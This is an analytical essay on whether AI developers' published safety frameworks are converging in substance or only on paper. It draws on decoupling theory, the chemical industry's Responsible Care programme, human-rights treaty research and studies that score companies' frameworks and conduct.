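# Judging convergence among AI developers' safety frameworks by text or by practice

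## What safety frameworks promise and what convergence would mean

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. They address rare but very large harms, chiefly from attacks with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

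At least twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks, and the documents look alike. This similarity alone does not show that the industry is settling on a common way of handling dangerous models, because developers may not follow the procedures they publish and may follow others they have never fully written down.

### From threshold to decision

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first one appeared that September, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The core of a framework is what the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer applies stated protections. In the report's example, the developer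 of a model that could meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would have to tighten security, control access and monitor use in real time.

A hypothetical model, M, illustrates the steps. Its developer follows the procedure OpenAI published in April 2025 and sets its thresholds before M exists. OpenAI set two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. At this stage, the public document is the framework itself.

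Before release, staff run automated tests on M, having set a warning score for each in advance. They test a variant that rarely refuses, with the best available software around it, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. M scores above the warning level. The staff compile the results in an internal Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group may ask for more evidence, such as red-teaming by biologists (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous help) or a laboratory study by an outside party. If the developer releases M, it normally describes the tests in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

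The group then decides whether M has crossed the threshold. It has no formula for this, and considers both the scores and how far it trusts the tests. The developer may then publish a capability determination, a statement that a named model has reached a threshold, has not reached it, or might have. This can appear in the system card or separately. OpenAI published one separately on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. The company had reached that conclusion the night before.

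If the group places M at High, the developer must identify how M could contribute to severe harm, choose protections against each possibility, and measure how well they work. It might train M to refuse, monitor what users ask, or admit only trusted customers. An internal Safeguards Report sets out the evidence and the remaining risk. Its public counterpart, a safeguard report, may be only a chapter of the system card.

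In the last step, the Safety Advisory Group recommends release, further testing or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership decides, overseen by a board committee. The company may not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. With a Critical model, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI gives its reasons for a release in a system card, but it may or may not publish a statement tying a postponement to the framework. It promised to publish results for "major deployments", so outsiders will usually learn more about released models than about postponed ones. It also reserved the right to redact or summarise those results.

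Anthropic has moved away from this sequence by loosening the "then" half of the commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the thresholds, but since a rewrite in February 2026 the company has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit unilaterally to the industry-wide measures. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models together, and a roadmap of goals that it will grade itself against but does not regard as hard commitments.

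### How the Seoul commitments spread the form

Without a diplomatic push, safety frameworks might have remained limited to a few laboratories. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu, and each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

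The commitments largely settled what the frameworks would contain. In the copy held by the policy archive AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, assess whether a model has breached them, explain how they will keep risks within them, and set out what they will do if they cannot. In the extreme case, they will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promise the public evidence of their conduct, in addition to a written framework. They will be transparent about how they carry out these steps, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information, and will explain how outsiders are involved, if at all, in assessing whether they adhere to their frameworks.

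Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number had more than doubled within the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). When METR compiled its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no such framework, while IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different type.

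Much of the resemblance therefore arises because companies that write to the same specification will produce similar documents, whatever they intend to do. They also read each other's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew partly on Meta's framework in setting its criteria for which risks to track.

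METR checked the twelve texts for nine common elements. All twelve contain measures to protect deployed models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a model. The more demanding elements are less common. Nine texts set capability thresholds, which are central to the if-then form, eight state conditions for halting development, and only seven address how to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

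### What would count as convergence

Counts like these describe similarity at one date, but convergence means that the differences between developers get smaller over time. To show it, one has to choose a feature, measure how far apart the developers are on it, and repeat the measurement on the same developers at a later date. If the average gap has shrunk, they have converged on that feature.

METR's figures illustrate how a snapshot can mislead. Its original report, in August 2024, covered three policies, all of which used capability thresholds. Sixteen months later, nine of twelve policies did. The lower share does not establish divergence, because the group had quadrupled in size and the figures don't show whether the original three had become more or less alike.

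Following one feature through dated versions reveals changes that a comparison at any single date would miss. Anthropic introduced paired reports on capabilities and safeguards in October 2024. OpenAI adopted the same pair in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around Risk Reports. On this point, the two companies' written procedures converged and then diverged within a year and a half.

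Convergence also depends on what is being compared, and wording is the shallowest level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use similar phrases to set a threshold for models that help people with modest skills or resources towards a weapon of mass harm. Even this agreement is partly superficial, because developers differ in how they assess that help. OpenAI compares it with what the tools of 2021 offered and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

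The next level down is procedure, which covers who runs the tests, how often, and who has the final say. At OpenAI, company leaders decide after receiving advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. For its highest risk score, NVIDIA requires approval from an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee. Two developers could share every threshold and still differ a good deal in how readily the people in charge act on an inconvenient test result.

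The level below procedure is decisions, meaning what developers do when they face comparable models. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues reported that November. The companies acted similarly, but there were only three of them and the similarity was in a single domain.

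The deepest level is the risk that remains after the decision. Two companies may both announce a filter against weapons questions, but one filter may be far easier to defeat. The public has the most reason to care about convergence at this level, but it is also the hardest to observe, partly because frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk to compare the results with.

Convergence could make developers' safeguards stronger or weaker, because some commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI reserved the option of lowering its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic promised to match competitors that have strong safety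 measures in certain scenarios involving highly capable models.

Substantive convergence means that developers' conduct becomes more alike in ways that matter for risk. Ceremonial convergence means that their documents become more alike without a matching change in conduct. It is related to decoupling, organisation theorists' term for a lasting gap between formal policy and practice.

### Judging by text or by practice

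One way to tell these apart is to rely on the text of the frameworks. It is public and dated, so a reader can compare developers clause by clause, even when their internal work isn't visible. The text also establishes what outsiders can hold a developer to, which a record of past behaviour cannot do. These commitments now have legal weight because California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

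Text can also shape conduct. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a public standard pushes a company to meet it because falling short would be embarrassing. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to certain kinds of misuse without a policy very like this one, since the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. This is an insider's judgement, and it cannot be checked against an Anthropic that had no policy. But it is a specific account of how a written policy could change what a company does, even if the policy is not binding.

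Text is a weak standard for judging convergence because developers keep revising it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision. Under a strict standard, which requires the account to identify both the commitment and the direction of the change, 64% of the changes went unannounced, compared with 30% under a lenient standard. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact shares should be treated with some caution because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the material independently, but the gap between weakening and strengthening is wide. Anthropic alone issued five versions between late February and early July 2026. A developer may also have more than one relevant text.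 OpenAI, for example, has both its Preparedness Framework and a *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company's practices align with new legal requirements.

The case for judging by practice starts from the fact that tests, filters, access controls and postponed releases might stop someone from building a weapon, while a written threshold alone cannot. Developers also have a motive to do less than their frameworks promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that pausing development is expensive, which creates strong incentives for superficial compliance. A comparison of documents would not detect superficial compliance.

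Outsiders depend on developers for most of what they know about testing and safeguards, and the developers choose how much detail to give. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that outside assessments of compliance were still limited because most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce and no standardised external audit existed. Anthropic has promised a third-party review roughly once a year, but the review will cover only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcome was safe.

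Because the commitments take an if-then form, a developer whose models stay below every threshold has no heightened safeguards to activate. Its record on those safeguards is blank whether it is conscientious or careless, so outsiders have little besides its text to compare. Outsiders also need the text to interpret what a developer does. If a company releases a model six weeks late, the model may have failed a safety test, or the company may have run short of chips or changed its marketing schedule. An outsider can attribute the delay to the framework only if a written condition required it and the company states that the condition was met.

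## What other voluntary and international rules show about text and conduct

The first safety framework appeared in 2023, so there is little history for judging whether developers do what they publish. Researchers have studied how published rules relate to conduct for much longer in other settings. Sociologists have asked why organisations adopt policies and then fail to follow them. Economists and lawyers have measured what happened after chemical companies joined a safety programme and after governments ratified human rights treaties.

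### Why organisations adopt rules they may not follow

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, separated an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, programmes, goals and written policies, from its daily work. They proposed that organisations adopt certain structures because people come to expect them of any responsible organisation. Having these structures brings legitimacy, resources and some protection from blame, whether or not the organisation's work improves. For example, a company with safety rules and No Smoking signs can fend off a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them. Most theorists of the time assumed that organisations created formal structures to coordinate complicated work.

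General rules often fit badly with particular tasks. An organisation loses legitimacy if it abandons the rules, but checking closely whether staff follow them creates a public record of its failures. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations therefore keep the rules and loosen their connection to the work. They called this decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals, leave goals vague and avoid inspecting results. Accrediting agencies, trustees and governments often go along with this because accepting credentials is easier than inspecting. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice, which is close to what ceremonial convergence means.

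Meyer and Rowan did not regard this decoupling as fraud. Staff may work hard and in good faith to make things work behind a formal structure that doesn't describe what they do, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether such organisations perform worse overall. They also thought that ceremony matters less where buyers can easily judge the product. An AI developer's customers can tell whether a model writes good code, but few of them can tell whether its safeguards would stop a capable attacker. If Meyer and Rowan are right, decoupling is more likely in the developer's safety work than in its product work.

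*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 2000, first published in 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations in an established field alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy their peers when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professions whose members carry the same standards from one employer to the next. The spread of safety frameworks shows signs of at least the first two, since governments obtained the Seoul commitments and OpenAI acknowledged borrowing from its competitors.

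Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not do what its policy requires. In means–ends decoupling, it does what the policy requires, but this does little to achieve the policy's purpose. An AI developer would show the first form if it promised to monitor its users for weapons questions but never switched the monitor on. It would show the second if it ran the monitor as promised but attackers defeated it by spreading their questions over several accounts. Checking whether the monitor was running would detect only the first problem.

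Bromley and Powell considered means–ends decoupling both more common and more consequential, because demands for accountability push organisations to align their practice with their policy. They expected it to make internal structures increasingly complex, cause constant reform and divert resources from core goals. AI developers constantly revise their frameworks, but the technology changes so fast that they would have to do so even if the frameworks worked well.

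A gap between a company's policy and its practice isn't enough to establish why the gap exists. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews. They found that companies under identical pressures departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where companies responded locally, without coordination across the firm, some of these departures were intentional and others emerged without intent. An AI developer that misses a commitment may be deceiving the public, or its teams may never have agreed on who would carry it out.

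### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Of the well-studied voluntary programmes, Responsible Care most resembles the safety frameworks. The main trade association of the US chemical industry created it in October 1989, after a decade of falling public opinion of the industry and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but did not specify how far to cut pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association required no outside verification. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox (2000) evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled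 any member for failing to meet its requirements.

King and Lenox could measure conduct because US factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to a federal register. They followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each facility, they estimated the emissions expected from its size and line of business in that year, and subtracted this from its actual emissions. A positive result meant the facility was dirtier than its peers. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved.

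Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but this result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, partly because that method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period. They concluded that the programme had probably not sped up its members' improvement, and were more cautious about saying that it had slowed it.

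The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same years. The comparison with non-members undermines the view that Responsible Care caused this improvement, which an observer with only the industry total might have accepted. The programme could still have helped indirectly, for example by directing public attention to the companies outside it.

King and Lenox also described how a common standard can act as a "smoke screen". Without a common standard, companies respond to outside pressure in different ways, which helps outsiders recognise the poor performers. These differences are harder to see once every company has signed the same code. The code can hide poor performers only while outsiders cannot measure performance directly. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, added a reason why a company might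 use a code this way. Failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry, so each firm has an incentive to leave the effort to others.

Later economists tried to account more directly for companies choosing whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its emissions. With data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, a less favorable result than King and Lenox's.

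But the same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. The estimate fell to 0.66 accidents when they matched members with similar non-members, so both methods found a benefit but its size is uncertain. Perhaps companies tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion damages the plant and makes the news, while routine emissions do neither. The estimates cannot confirm this, but they make it hard to call the whole programme either ceremonial or substantive. An AI developer could likewise take its commitments on cyberattacks seriously and neglect those on biological weapons.

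In an essay for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes draw on pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and need clear and impartial evaluation of compliance. Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory from 2005, which allowed economists to test his advice about impartial evaluation. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

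These null results are discouraging, though they don't prove that certification achieved nothing. Means–ends decoupling is one explanation. If the certifiers checked that companies had the procedures in the codes, and the codes set no limit on emissions, a company could pass without polluting less. Anthropic's promised annual review has a similar limitation because it covers procedures but not outcomes.

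The nuclear power industry had more success, according to work by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox discussed. US operators set up their own institute after concluding that they needed common standards, and Rees credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute dealt with fewer companies, which competed less, and it was backed by a government regulator. Twice it passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

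### What happened after countries ratified human rights treaties

Human rights treaties, unlike Responsible Care, are legally binding, but they too have few means of enforcement. A government that mistreats its own citizens does not directly harm other states, so those states have little reason to retaliate. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, examined whether ratification changed conduct, using data on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years.

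In a simple first comparison, Hathaway found that countries that had ratified treaties generally had better human rights ratings than those that had not, though the difference was often small. Hathaway later wrote that the two groups' average practices on torture were nearly impossible to tell apart.

A prosperous democracy may be more likely both to ratify a treaty and to behave well, so simply comparing ratifiers with other countries cannot show what the treaty did. Hathaway therefore estimated each country's expected rating from its wealth, level of democracy, wars, population and previous record, among other things, and checked whether ratifiers did better or worse than expected. No treaty was reliably associated with better practices across the whole group, and several were associated with worse ones. For example, countries that had ratified the Genocide Convention had worse ratings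 than expected in one version of the analysis, but not when Hathaway dropped the controls for each country's fixed characteristics.

Full democracies did somewhat better. Those that ratified the Convention on the Political Rights of Women had more women in parliament than expected, and ratifying the Genocide Convention was also associated with better ratings among democracies. But full democracies that ratified the Torture Convention had worse torture ratings than expected. Most of the favourable results disappeared when Hathaway included less complete democracies.

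Hathaway did not conclude that treaties cause abuse. Governments with poor records might be more inclined to ratify, and Hathaway could not find a suitable instrumental variable to rule this out. Observers might also learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified, but Hathaway doubted this, partly because the US State Department's reports seemed to judge countries more leniently just after ratification.

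Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying a treaty both declares a position and creates an obligation. When other countries reward the declaration and few people check a government's conduct, the government can ratify to relieve pressure for harder changes. A developer might publish a framework for the same reason, although the treaty data can't show whether any has.

*Justice Lost*, a 2007 article that reviewed the evidence, reported that later quantitative studies had found signs of improvement in democracies and in countries becoming democratic. The article itself focused on the most repressive states, where reform is most needed. For AI, this difference between countries is a reason not to average over all developers. A framework may have most effect where staff, directors or courts can hold managers to it, and least at the companies whose conduct causes most concern.

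### Why good compliance can mislead

Even a record of perfect compliance can mislead if the rules required nothing new. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, argued that high compliance with treaties may mean that the treaties are shallow. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deep agreements give members more reason to cheat, so they tend to need stronger enforcement. If nearly everyone complies with an agreement that nobody enforces, its members may have promised very little.

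Two hypothetical AI developers would each apply the same four safeguards without a framework. The first promises those four and applies them all, while the second promises ten and applies seven. The first has complied fully, but its framework has changed nothing. The second has broken three promises, but its framework may have produced three extra safeguards. Ranking them by compliance rate would put the first ahead, which is the wrong order for anyone who cares about risk. Broken promises still matter because others may have relied on them, but they don't measure how much a framework changed a developer's conduct.

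Holden Karnofsky's claim about the effect of Anthropic's policy is difficult to check because it is hard to know what a developer would have done without such a policy.

Members of an agreement may behave well because it constrains them, or because of selection, meaning that only those who already intended to behave well joined. One test case is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Members that choose to accept it commit not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons studied 133 countries and found that acceptance had a significant influence on conduct, even after controlling for most of the obvious reasons to impose restrictions. Hathaway contrasted this success with human rights treaties and noted that information about compliance with Article VIII is readily available.

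Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the countries that accepted Article VIII differed from the others in ways that Simmons's controls did not capture. For example, a government's unrecorded determination to open its economy could lead it both to sign and to comply. After modelling such hidden differences, von Stein found that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments. On this view, a signature still helps outsiders identify the governments that are likely to keep their markets open, even though it doesn't make them do so.

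Persuading a careless AI developer to publish a safety framework may achieve a good deal if frameworks constrain developers, but will achieve little if they mainly identify the careful ones. Comparing developers with and without frameworks cannot show which is true, because companies that publish may have been more careful from the start. Following the same developer before and after adoption helps, but its intentions, its models or the law may have been changing at the same time.

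Selection worked in the opposite direction in Responsible Care, where dirtier firms were more likely to be members. Joining is therefore not always a sign of good intentions, and researchers have to establish the direction of the bias in each case.

### Promises that wait for a condition

Researchers studying chemical plants and treaties had a continuous record of conduct to examine, because factories emit something every year and governments must refrain from torture every day. The if-then promises in AI developers' safety frameworks leave no such record until a model reaches a threshold, so until then researchers cannot tell which developers would keep them.

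Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the condition has been met. A developer that releases a model on schedule may have found no dangerous ability, found one and applied the safeguards in time, or found one and released the model anyway. The developer usually also decides whether the condition has been met, so a company under commercial pressure could avoid pausing, without openly breaking its promise, by interpreting an ambiguous test as a pass.

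A promise may have had an effect even if no visible event, such as a delay, followed from it. Because of its framework, a developer might avoid training a model that it could not safely release, or build safeguards months in advance.

### How much a delay should change one's mind

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much these uncertainties matter. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's framework binds. If it binds, meeting the trigger leads to a delay 90% of the time. If it does not bind, or if the trigger has not been met, delays happen only for ordinary reasons such as a shortage of chips.

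By Bayes' rule, the observer should multiply the odds that the framework binds by the probability of what happened if it binds, and divide by the probability of what happened if it does not. A delay has probability 0.9*t* + *d*(1 − *t*) if the framework binds and *d* if it does not, where *t* is the chance that the trigger was met and *d* is the chance of an ordinary delay.

If the trigger was certainly met and ordinary delays are rare, at 10%, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.1, and the observer's confidence that the framework binds should rise from 50% to 90%. If ordinary delays are common, at 60%, the same event should raise confidence only to 60%. The table gives the results for other cases, also starting from 50%.

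| Chance that the trigger was met | Chance of an ordinary delay | Belief that the framework binds, after a delay | Belief after no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% or 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 64% | 48% |
| 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| 100% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 60% | 51% | 48% |
| 50% | 60% | 56% | 38% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

A punctual release counts heavily against a developer if the trigger was certainly met, but is almost worthless as evidence if it probably wasn't. The number of times the trigger was met also matters. Suppose a developer has released three models, all of which met the trigger, and delayed only one. If 10% of releases are delayed for ordinary reasons and each release is treated as independent, the delay multiplies the odds by nine and each punctual release divides them by nine. An observer who heard only about the delay would end at 90%, but one who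 counted all three releases would end at 10%, well below the starting point.

A developer's explanation can make a delay more informative. Suppose again that the trigger was certainly met and that ordinary delays are common, at 60%. If a developer with a non-binding framework would blame the framework for only one in six of its delays, while a developer with a binding one would always give the true reason, the chance of a delay blamed on the framework is 10% when the framework isn't binding. The observer's confidence that it is binding then rises to 90% instead of 60%. The explanation is much weaker evidence if companies often prefer citing safety to admitting a technical failure.

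The 90% figure for a binding framework may also be too high, because a developer that takes its framework seriously may prepare the required safeguards early and so rarely need to delay. If meeting the trigger causes a delay only 30% of the time under a binding framework, and ordinary delays remain at 10%, a punctual release lowers confidence from 50% to 44% rather than to 10%. An outsider would have to examine the safeguards on the released model to tell a well-prepared developer from one that ignored its own rule.

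## Studies that score what companies wrote and what they did

Several groups have scored AI companies so that outsiders can compare them. Some grade how much each company's safety framework commits it to do. Others grade what companies have done, based on public evidence. If the two kinds of score rank companies similarly, outsiders could use the frameworks as a rough guide to conduct, which is harder to find out about.

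### Scores for the text

The most detailed scores for the frameworks' text come from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to score each of the twelve frameworks that METR had counted. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

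One criterion is whether a framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each domain. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%, and one that partially addresses it gets 25%. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

In the 2026 revision of the study, the median framework scores 18%. Anthropic's scores highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%, and Cohere's scores lowest at 8%. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, is third with 24%, though Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. The scores are low partly because the study compares the frameworks with practices that older industries have had decades to develop. But some of the gaps are basic. No framework scores above 10% for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet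 identified, and all twelve score below 25% on defining how much risk is tolerable.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. This "peer ceiling" is 54%, three times the median score. They take this as a sign that companies could do much better without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. For example, only Anthropic describes in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks score zero on internal audit.

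The peer ceiling is also a rough measure of how alike the frameworks are. If one company scored 80% on auditing and 0% on monitoring, and another scored the reverse, each would average 40% but their ceiling would be 80%. If their frameworks were identical, the ceiling would equal the average. The gap between Anthropic's 34% and the actual ceiling of 54% suggests that different companies are strong on different points, and that their documents are less alike than METR's list of common elements implies. Some of the gap may be noise, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select scores that were too generous by mistake.

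A company can score well without having a good process. It might earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch anything, or for promising an audit by someone who lacks the expertise. It might also ignore what it wrote. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a short document describing the model and its tests), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

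The scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced the following February. An outsider who updated the scores from companies' announcements would probably rate the companies too favourably. Under the strict standard in his study of framework revisions, Zhu found that companies failed to announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

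### Scores for conduct

Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that few outsiders have assessed whether developers do what their own frameworks require. They also listed, among the gaps in the evidence, how far companies are meeting their voluntary commitments and what obstacles they face. The larger studies of conduct measure it against some standard other than the developers' own frameworks.

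One such standard is a set of eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen against these commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Most of today's safety frameworks did not exist then, so the results are best read as a record of that period.

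Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers independently scored every pairing of a company with an indicator, 480 in total. They agreed on 363, about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. A commitment to "protecting children", for instance, doesn't make clear what a company must do to meet it. The team gave Meta the point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. In general, the team credited helpful steps and did not deduct points for conduct that worked against them.

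The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. This average is not comparable with the 18% median for the frameworks, because the criteria and marking scales differ. The higher figure therefore does not mean that companies do more than they write.

Results varied widely by topic. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, 64% on public reporting, 55% on research into societal risks and 53% on sharing information with each other and with governments. They averaged only 35% on both red-teaming and using AI to address society's greatest challenges, and 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

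Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, for which Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their summary and 23% in their results table. The two figures differ only because Palantir, a data-analysis company, is counted as 0% in the lower one and 100% in the higher one.

The 92% average for marking content is high partly because half of the sixteen companies did not develop models that produce audio or images, and most of those met the commitment without having to do anything. Among the eight companies that did develop such models, the average was still 84%.

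The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September (69% versus 45%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. That would be a selection effect, like the one von Stein argued for among countries that accepted the International Monetary Fund's rules. The study cannot confirm or rule this out because it has no measure of what the companies were doing before they signed.

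### An index that covers both

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers a wider range of practices. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and the institute's own survey, which five of the companies answered.

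Seven outside experts then reviewed the evidence, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. They gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged these grades, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0, to get a score for each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

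| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

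The overall score mixes text with practice. The safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, although the reviewers assigned their own grades. In the risk assessment domain, reviewers were told to look at tests that companies have run on their current models instead of stated commitments. The current harms domain covers results, such as performance on safety benchmarks and reported incidents. Elsewhere in the index, companies can gain credit for signing an international code or endorsing a public statement on superintelligence. A company could therefore raise its overall score by rewriting its framework, running a new test or signing a code or statement.

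Even the domain grades mix what companies wrote with what they did. Z.ai (the company that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework, but reviewers gave them a D- in that domain, partly because they had dedicated safety teams. The grades for risk assessment depend heavily on documents such as system cards, so a company that ran good tests but published little about them would score badly.

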